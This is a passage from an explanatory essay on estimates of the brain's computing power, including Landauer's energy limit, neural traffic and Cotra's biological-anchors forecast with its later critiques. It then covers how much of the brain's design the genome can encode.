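Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, as Rolf Landauer argued in 1961. A memory cell that holds one bit may be in either of two states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possibility, so the cell's entropy (a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in) falls. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The smallest possible amount is

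E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, E comes to about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts are 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3×10^-21), or about 7×10^21, bits per second. This is generous, because by loose estimates 40% of the energy goes into maintaining the cells and not into signalling.

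Carlsmith wanted to turn the limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. If the brain worked like this, it could perform at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Real multiplier circuits also discard intermediate results, erasing about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

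But the brain may not work like this. A computation erases no information if its inputs can be recovered from its outputs. Adding two numbers loses information if only the sum is kept, but not if one of the numbers is kept too. In theory, engineers can rewrite any computation in this reversible form using modestly more time and memory, although some dispute remains over the details. So a limit on erasures does not, in principle, limit useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring a product of two primes. The primes and their product determine each other, so finding the primes need not erase anything, but it takes a great many operations.

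To get from erasures to FLOP/s, Carlsmith needed reasons to think that the brain does not compute reversibly. The physicist Jess Riedel suggested to him that perception consists largely of discarding information, as when the brain reduces the input from trillions of photons to something as simple as which way to dodge a flying rock. Carlsmith found the evidence from the brain's hardware stronger. A reversible computer must waste almost no energy, whereas one spike in the cortex releases more than 10^10 times the Landauer minimum. The brain is also warm, noisy and reliant on diffusion, which always increases entropy.

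The brain's main fuel is ATP, and splitting one molecule of it releases about 36 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain splits at most about 2×10^20 molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that it needs to split at least ten to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. If he is right, 2×10^19 FLOP/s would be enough for the brain's tasks. The figure of 2×10^21, which comes from giving every neuron its own seven-layer network, would then be at least 100 times what those tasks require.

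Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain very probably takes no more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, but he did not consider the method conclusive. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told him that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible. Christiano pointed out that if evolution had found useful reversible operations early on, brains might have relied on them from the start. Carlsmith was most persuaded by arguments about how much energy brain tissue wastes, and these would work almost as well without Landauer's principle.

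The limit applies only to the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks. An emulation that tracked single molecules could still need far more, as in the last rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The limit also doesn't narrow the low end of the estimates, since it is equally compatible with 10^13 and 10^19.

### Traffic between neurons

If the brain, like a well-designed computer, has enough communication to match its computation, the traffic between neurons is evidence of how much it computes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, by a research group that studies the future of AI, measures this traffic in traversed edges per second. The unit comes from a test for supercomputers, in which a machine searches a huge random network of points and links and scores the number of links it follows each second. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike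 that reaches a synapse as one link followed:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings scored 0.23×10^14, just inside this range. The comparison ignores communication within neurons and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step of the search. The two networks also differ in shape, with about 32 links per point in the test and thousands per neuron.

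AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the result into an estimate of computation. Eight supercomputers performed a fairly steady 500 or so FLOP/s for each traversal per second, and the same ratio would give the brain between 10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio holds for brains. The traffic estimate starts by multiplying synapses by firing rate, as Carlsmith did, although AI Impacts described it as relatively independent of estimates of computation. The main difference is the number of operations per spike. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100, based on what synapses do, while AI Impacts in effect used the supercomputers' figure of 500.

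Christiano suggested a version that starts from neurons' spikes, without counting synapses. At about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain sends 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances. A graphics processor that performs 10^14 FLOP/s moves 10 times the brain's short-distance traffic to and from its own memory, and 300 times the brain's long-distance traffic to other chips. If the brain and the chip are about equally well designed, the brain probably computes no more than the chip does.

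However, a comparison of storage points the other way. The chip holds 3×10^10 bytes, so at one byte per synapse it would take 3,000 to 30,000 chips to store the brain's synapses, and those chips together would perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The result depends on which feature one matches. Carlsmith had not checked the traffic figures and gave them little weight.

### Ten bits per second

The brain takes in far more information than it expresses through behaviour. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so how hard a typist hits the keys does not count. A typist copying English at 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character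 carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

They also looked at people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder did it in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. The results vary more than the headline figure of 10 bits per second suggests, from about 5 for choosing between responses in a laboratory to 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested and puts the rate in the tens.

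The senses take in far more information than behaviour uses. Each of the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6×10^9 in total. Zheng and Meister calculate that behaviour uses about one bit in every 10^8, and say this ratio "may be the largest unexplained number in brain science". The retina does some of this filtering before the signal reaches the brain. By their own figures, the optic nerve carries at most 10^8 bits per second, which reduces the ratio to 10^7.

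The low figure depends on what counts as behaviour. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) similarly argues that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body and in lower-level neural control. The rate may not be fixed, either. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of people's movements from the part that corrects errors, and found that the information in the corrections rose as the task got harder.

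Even if the figure is right, the brain could still be doing a lot of computation. A chess player's choice among 32 legal moves carries at most five bits, whether the player thinks for an hour or moves at random. Carlsmith cites a case in which factoring a number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on one processor core, or about 6×10^19 clock ticks at 2.1 billion ticks a second.

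Zheng and Meister present their result as a puzzle about what neurons are for. They think the fast "outer" brain, which handles the senses and muscles, plausibly needs its many neurons, but they know of no good explanation for the number in the "inner" brain, which handles the few bits that control behaviour. The counting method gives too high a figure if those inner neurons are mostly redundant, but it may not if they sift through many possibilities before each choice. Meister, whom Carlsmith had consulted for his study, leaned towards redundancy.

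The result bears more directly on how much a person can learn. At 10 bits per second, a person would take in about 2.5×10^10 bits over 80 years. That is near the bottom of the range Turing reported for the brain's storage, and thousands of times less than the brain would hold at one bit per synapse. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little. The visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a world with 40 degrees of orientations instead of 180, which amounts to log2(180/40), or only about 2 bits. However, this calculation counts a single statistic of what the kittens saw and leaves out skills such as balance.

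### Whether the methods confirm one another

Most of the estimates overlap with the range from counting synapses. Whether this counts as confirmation depends on where their inputs came from.

| Estimate | Taken from the brain | Taken from machines or guessed | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec | Size relative to the retina | 100 calculations per detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural networks | Size relative to the retina | Size of the networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
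| Visual cortex | Neuron counts | An image classifier and its share of the work | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Energy limit | Power and temperature | Bits erased per operation | At most 10^19 to 7×10^21 |
| Traffic, AI Impacts | Synapse count and firing rate | Ratio in eight supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |
| Traffic, Christiano | Spikes and bits per spike | One graphics processor | At most 10^14 |

The AI Impacts estimate is itself a count of synapses, so it cannot confirm another one. The visual cortex estimate does not use synapses, but it depends on two guesses that could have moved it by several orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith already had a range in mind when he made them. He used the estimate only as weak evidence that the range is not much too low. The overlap between the ranges is also less surprising because each covers three or four orders of magnitude.

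The people overlap too, since Dario Amodei's arguments prompted the study and included versions of both the counting and the functional methods. The high estimates are not independent of one another either. The figures for the retina networks and for Beniaguev's model of a single neuron both come from training a network to predict spikes and then counting its operations. If such networks are generally larger than they need to be, both figures are too high for the same reason. The later, much smaller model of the same type of cell suggests that Beniaguev's network was larger than it needed to be.

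The energy limit is arguably the most independent check, since it starts from the brain's power and temperature and needs no count of its parts. Carlsmith notes that many of the arguments for it would hold even if the other methods were wrong about how neurons compute. The limit gives only an upper bound, so it supports his view that the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more than 10^21 FLOP/s but does not help show that 10^15 is enough.

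## What the estimates were used to predict, and how the predictions fared

Nobody can directly measure a living brain's computation in FLOP/s, so estimates of it are hard to test directly. But since the 1970s people have used them to forecast when machines will match human abilities, and those forecasts can be checked against what happens.

### From fast computers to capable machines

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves as fast as its researchers' computers do. A program could follow a white line at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and a road at 100 MIPS. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers still worked at about 1 MIPS, and he blamed the field's slow progress on this. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to recognise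 speech and drive across the country. From his retina calculation, he estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Extending the trend in prices, he predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec used chess to check his figure for the brain. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. The match was nearly equal, which would fit the figure if Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Moravec thought that efficiency was plausible but had no separate evidence for it, and a different guess would have supported a different figure equally well.

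The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same inference from a higher estimate. In 2001 he put the brain at 2×10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. At the price of the 2020 graphics processor that Carlsmith describes, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, so even with three more years of falling prices, Kurzweil's forecast was several hundred times too high. Moravec's forecast looks much better, because $1,000 will buy about 1.6×10^14 FLOP/s in 2030 if prices halve every two and a half years.

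But fast hardware did not bring human-level machines. In 1988 Moravec scaled up from the retina by neuron count instead of volume, which gave 10^13. He expected supercomputers of that speed, and with them human-level AI, by about 2010. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s, but that no robotics researcher could use them. In 1974 he had put the brain at 10^12 and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in ten years. Colleagues found even that figure horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the day were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

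The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech, where progress had followed hardware, because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Moravec replied that most human skill is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computing and knowledge. He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress, but conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormously faster machines.

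His figure also left out training, since it covers the computation needed to run a finished mind but not to produce one. Moravec expected factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, to train programs and copy them into robots, but he did not account for this in his predicted date. Yudkowsky points out that the omission was hard to see in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program and simply ran it. Engineers began spending thousands to billions of times more computation on training a system than on running it only after neural networks took over the field.

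### Adding the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to repair the inference. TAI stands for transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP a developer would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford them. She used about 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's conclusion, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run. Her main formula was

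training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. P is the number of adjustable parameters, which she put at about 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which she estimated from how data requirements grow in existing networks. H, the horizon, is the length of each example in subjective seconds, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A word or two may be enough to judge a program that completes sentences, but judging one that runs a company might take months. Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest uncertainty.

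Cotra combined six "biological anchors", each a different way of estimating an amount of training from biology. The medians below are from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the weights are Cotra's.

| Anchor | Where the amount comes from | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
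| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
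| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is closest to Moravec's reasoning. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds does 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised this total a thousandfold, partly because machines need far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Even so, she gave the anchor little weight, because she thought some company would probably have paid for that much computation already if it were enough.

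For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She treated this total as close to an upper limit, because engineers can search for a good design more efficiently than natural selection does. She wrote that her weights for the anchors depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person, and she did not derive them from data.

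To turn FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She arrived at a probability of about 8% for transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her aggressive assumptions moved the median to 2040 and her conservative ones to 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

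### An objection to the whole method

Yudkowsky thinks no repair of this kind can work. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be charted reliably, and a fact about the brain does not supply the other two. He compares the method with a forecast based on energy. Nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because machines use energy in a completely different way from brains. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

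The comparison weakens Moravec's forecast more than Cotra's. Cotra used the brain only for the size of the network, and estimated the computation needed to train it from measurements of real networks. But her forecast assumed that engineers would continue training large networks in similar ways, and Yudkowsky did not expect them to keep doing so for thirty years. He thought they would look for methods that needed less computation, so he expected human-level AI sooner than she did.

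He also tested her assumption that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years as algorithms improve. If this had held in the past, researchers in 2006 could have built a program that played Go at a professional level with the methods they had and only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which reached that level a decade later. He found this absurd, because the neural networks of 2006 could make little use of extra computing power. He also suspected that this loosely determined parameter had allowed the calculation to put human-level AI thirty years away, as forecasts always do according to an old joke in the field.

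Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date of human-level AI. The calculation sets an upper limit only if scaling up the networks of 2020 would produce human-level AI, which Yudkowsky doubted. He guessed that a brain-sized GPT-3 would perform only about as well as GPT-4 could be expected to.

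### Why the date looks too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast and found most of its assumptions sound. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and Cotra had come close on both spending and the price of computation. The large error was in the forecast's assumption about the efficiency of algorithms.

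Alexander took his numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who revised her model in 2023, with Epoch AI's measurements. The quantity that matters is "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had assumed it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Efficiency tripled every year, whereas they had expected it to rise by 30%. On a logarithmic scale, the unexpected gain in efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

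Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve more slowly on a broad goal than on a single benchmark. Later research found that efficiency can rise ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had also pointed out how little evidence supported it.

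When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. The corrected rates account for only part of the change from Cotra's date, because Davidson had also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The new date is still a forecast. Cotra's forecast has not strictly failed, since she gave even odds that transformative AI would arrive after about 2052, and she set a high bar for it, a rise in economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. Some people still defend a median in the 2040s for AI that meets this definition.

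Alexander judged her forecast against what informed people now expect, and measurements of AI progress support him. METR, which measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reported that by early 2026 this length was growing about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024, and forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The tasks in METR's original test mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to find longer ones.

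One reply to Alexander's retrospective argued that he had been too kind to Cotra's model. It said that much of the recent progress came from letting AI models do more computation while they answer a question, which Cotra's model left out. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had treated the change as a real but minor departure from the trend. Another reader defended his view, arguing that extra computation per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace growth in training for long.

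The same critic took the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation by worms, as a sign that the method had lost touch with reality. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing all but the most plausible one hardly moves the predicted date. But this is largely because Cotra put 35% of the weight below the medium-horizon anchor and 35% above it, so the median had to fall near the middle regardless of the estimates about worms or genomes behind the outer anchors.

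Cotra estimated how much less efficient machines are than brains partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment relayed by Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, observes that most such comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But her model needs a figure for the algorithms of 2020 in particular, because it counts their improvement from that year.

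Yudkowsky's view of the date has held up better than Cotra's. He expected AI sooner, and he had singled out the parameter that turned out to be wrong. But he did not give a rate of his own, and his guess that networks like GPT-3 would level off at about GPT-4's level has fared badly. Their descendants are far more capable than GPT-4, although engineers have also changed how they train and run the models.

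### How far the forecasts test the brain figure

The brain figure enters Cotra's calculation twice, because a model that does more computation per second also tends to have more parameters and so needs more training data. Multiplying the figure by ten therefore multiplies the training computation by about a hundred. Developers would achieve that hundredfold increase in about three and a half years at the growth rate she assumed, 3.6 times a year, and in about two years at the measured rate, 10.7 times a year. Her medium-horizon anchor requires about twelve orders of magnitude more training computation than GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP. Growth on that scale takes about 22 years at the assumed rate and less than 12 at the measured one. A tenfold error in the brain figure would thus have mattered much less than the error in the growth rate.

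For the same reason, the arrival of human-level AI in 2030 would be weak evidence about whether the brain performs 10^14 or 10^16 FLOP/s. If the true figure were ten times lower than Cotra assumed, horizons a hundred times longer would give the same total, and she thought horizons could plausibly vary by a factor of a billion.

The lifetime anchor is a somewhat closer test, since it uses only the brain's speed, the length of a childhood and an allowance for inefficiency. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP by 2020 standards. That exceeds the anchor's median of 10^28, yet economic growth is far below 30% a year. This is mild evidence that Cotra was right to give the anchor little weight. It could mean that the brain computes more than 10^15 FLOP/s or that machines learn even less efficiently than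 she allowed, but we can't tell which from the date alone.

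## Whether the brain has a short description

Cotra based one of her anchors on the size of the human genome. Some optimists also use it to argue that the brain's descriptive complexity is low, so that people can hope to work out its design. The argument has four steps:

1. The genome, a person's complete set of DNA, contains the design of the brain.
2. The genome is short. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds. Recording which kind takes 2 bits, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.
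3. The brain's design is shorter still, because the genome repeats itself a great deal and much of it concerns the rest of the body.
4. People can find a design that short.

Kurzweil gave figures for the third step in 2010. According to a press report that the biologist PZ Myers attacked in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression, which discards no information, would shrink the genome to about 50 million bytes. He estimated that about half of that concerned the brain, which left 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

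A list of the brain's connections would be vastly longer. To name one neuron out of 86 billion takes log2(86×10^9), or about 36 bits, so to name the target of every synapse would take

36 bits × 10^14 synapses = 3.6×10^15 bits = 450 terabytes

This is about 580,000 times the size of the genome, and changing the assumptions makes little difference. If each synapse could reach only 10,000 nearby cells, about 13 bits would be enough to identify its target, and the full list would still take up 160 terabytes. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) made nearly the same calculation and concluded that the genome must hold rules for wiring the brain, because it is too small to list every connection. A rule as short as "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Only a very small nervous system could do without such rules.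 For the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a table showing which of them connect needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

The physicist Michael Nielsen estimated a similar size for the design by a different method in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumed for the sake of argument that half of these bits account for the differences between the brains, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to some 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles. He thought that one person might never understand so much, but that a group of specialists perhaps could. The estimate leaves out what humans and chimpanzees share, and Nielsen admitted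 that the key to intelligence might lie there, though he guessed that it doesn't.

### How far the genome compresses

Kurzweil's compression of the genome from 800 million bytes to 50 million would be a reduction of 94%, but the best existing programs manage about 25%, according to the blogger Dynomight in *How Much Information is in DNA?* Some programs reach 99%, but they store only a person's differences from a reference genome, which leaves out everything people have in common and therefore nearly all of the design.

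A shorter description would have to leave out DNA that does nothing. Dynomight suggests asking how short the DNA could be and still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities, and guesses that 75% to 98% of it could be removed. Both copies of a person's chromosomes together store about 12 billion bits, so 30 to 375 megabytes would remain. (The essay gives 60 to 750 because it counts the two bits per letter twice.) Kurzweil's 50 million bytes is within this range, but the range is a guess. Barely 2% of the genome consists of genes that code for proteins, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026), but the genome also contains hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, which help to switch genes on. Biologists still do not know where all of them are.

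Nielsen's figure may also be too low. It corresponds to about 4% of the genome, in line with the older count in *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes*, which gives 1.23% for single letters and about 3% for longer insertions and deletions. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) included the repetitive regions that earlier comparisons had left out, and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another's. The range covers several species, and repeated DNA holds less information than its length suggests, so these percentages cannot simply replace the 4% in Nielsen's calculation.

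These corrections weaken the smaller figures more than the argument. Even without compression, one copy of the genome holds at most 775 megabytes of information, which is still tiny beside 450 terabytes. But at Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line, the estimate of a million lines of code would rise to 31 million.

### The cell that reads the genome

Myers objected to the first step. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. In his view, the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. By his reckoning, Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes, yet biologists could not have learned what it does from its sequence alone, and found out only by altering related proteins and measuring the effects.

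Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had used it only to show that the brain's design is simpler than people think. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it. He argued that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games contain equally little information.

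Descriptive complexity makes it possible to say which of them is right. "Run this process on these ingredients" is itself a description of whatever the process produces. So if development followed fixed rules, it could not add descriptive complexity, however intricate it was. The shortest description of a newborn's brain can't be much longer than the sum of

genome + the cell that reads it + what the surroundings supply + chance events

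A reply in the discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of Minecraft, a game that generates whole worlds from a short number called a seed. Finding a useful arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would require trying about 2^100 seeds. Growth from a seed therefore doesn't remove the need to find the information in a useful design. But Myers is right that the genome supplies only part of the total information. His processor example shows this too, because the information in the software came from programmers, who are outside the chip.

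The size of the second term is unknown. In a discussion at Asimov Press, which published Dynomight's essay, one participant asked how many bits it would take to describe a machine that could take in DNA and build a human cell. Presumably it would take a lot, but nobody there could give a number. An optimist can reply that the genome also encodes the cell's proteins and the RNA molecules that help regulate its genes, so the sum should not count them twice. That leaves the arrangement of molecules in the fertilised egg and the laws of chemistry.

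The laws of chemistry are short but hard to compute with, which undermines the step from bytes of DNA to lines of code. Chemistry happens in a cell without any code, but a programmer who wanted to run the genome as a description of the brain would have to simulate it. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity accounts for this extra code, since translating a description from one language to another adds at most the fixed length of an interpreter. Nobody knows how long a usable interpreter for DNA would be, and it could easily exceed 25 million bytes.

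Biologists also disagree about whether the genome is a description. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* treats genomic "encoding" as a metaphor that assumes a normal environment. Quanta Magazine rejects both "blueprint" and "algorithm" because the same regulatory protein can switch a gene on in one cell type and off in another. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a system that has learned the patterns in many examples and can produce new ones. None of these views raises the 775-megabyte limit on what the DNA contributes, though the first two suggest that the other terms matter more than Kurzweil allowed.

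### What experience adds

Kurzweil claimed only that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". The neurologist Steven Novella replied in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language, so the environment helps build the brain's basic systems as well as supplying its memories.

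*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes how a network with a short definition can become very complex by learning from its surroundings. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and people who understand the code completely cannot explain how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. The weights are hard to compress because they depend on facts about the world that are also hard to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short rule would generate such facts. People have this kind of knowledge about some 30,000 categories of objects. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect the brain to have a compact part, made up of anatomy and learning rules, and a part as complicated as the person's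 experience.

Their argument limits what we can learn about an adult from the genome, but it does not make the genome less useful to someone who wants to build a machine that learns. If a program could reach human level after a childhood's worth of experience, its author would not need to write down what a child learns.

Experience may not account for most of the 450 terabytes either. A lifetime's intake at Zheng and Meister's rate is only about 3 gigabytes, or four times the size of the genome. The senses receive far more, and some of it may shape the wiring without reaching behaviour. Chance is another likely source. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil himself estimated that the wiring contains a million times as much information as the genome, and explained that the genome specifies processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves. Random detail lengthens a complete description,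 like the coin tosses on a disk, without making the design more elaborate.

How much of this detail has to be copied depends on the aim. An emulation of a particular person would need at least some of it, and Myers pointed out that a uniform array of modules would not reproduce Kurzweil. He added that even a generic brain would not work if all its pyramidal neurons were identical. That is plausible, but growth rules with some randomness would make the neurons differ without the description having to list each difference.

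### Whether the cortex repeats one algorithm

A design of 775 megabytes could consist of a few principles with minor adjustments or of thousands of unrelated mechanisms, and the first would be much easier to work out. Optimists therefore often add that the cortex uses much the same circuit, or the same learning algorithm, throughout. Kurzweil said that the cortex repeats one pattern-recognition module about a billion times, and that the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, repeats a simpler one about ten billion times.

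The best evidence for a shared algorithm is an experiment that Mriganka Sur's team reported in 2000, which Nielsen describes. The team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed groups of cells that responded to particular orientations, arranged in a map like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond to lights using this region. The same tissue can evidently learn to process sound or sight depending on what it receives. But the tests measured only crude vision, and the experiment involved only two sensory areas, which Zador notes have similar wiring anyway.

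On the other side, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that intelligence comes from the diversity of the brain's parts, since the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which do different jobs. These specialised regions sit in similar places in everyone. Nielsen answers that one principle might produce all these differences, as gravity produces the motions of both planets and comets. That is possible, but the analogy isn't evidence for it. Novella questions how repetitive the modules are, because each copy has its own pattern of connections to other regions and neuroscientists don't know how redundant those patterns are. He thinks Kurzweil's picture fits the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view, much better than the regions that handle abstract thought.

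### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck", because whatever an animal inherits has to pass through the genome. The genome's compact rules must carry a good deal of specific skill, so he does not conclude that they supply only a general learning algorithm. Colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice of one species raised by foster mothers of another still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He suspects that the limit is an advantage, since it favours general rules over details that suit only one situation. Evolution could have produced a longer genome, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one.

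In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested whether a few rules can encode a skill. They used a large artificial network with 636,010 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and a small network to represent the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular tags of real neurons. The small network used the labels of two neurons to calculate the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting connection strengths, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

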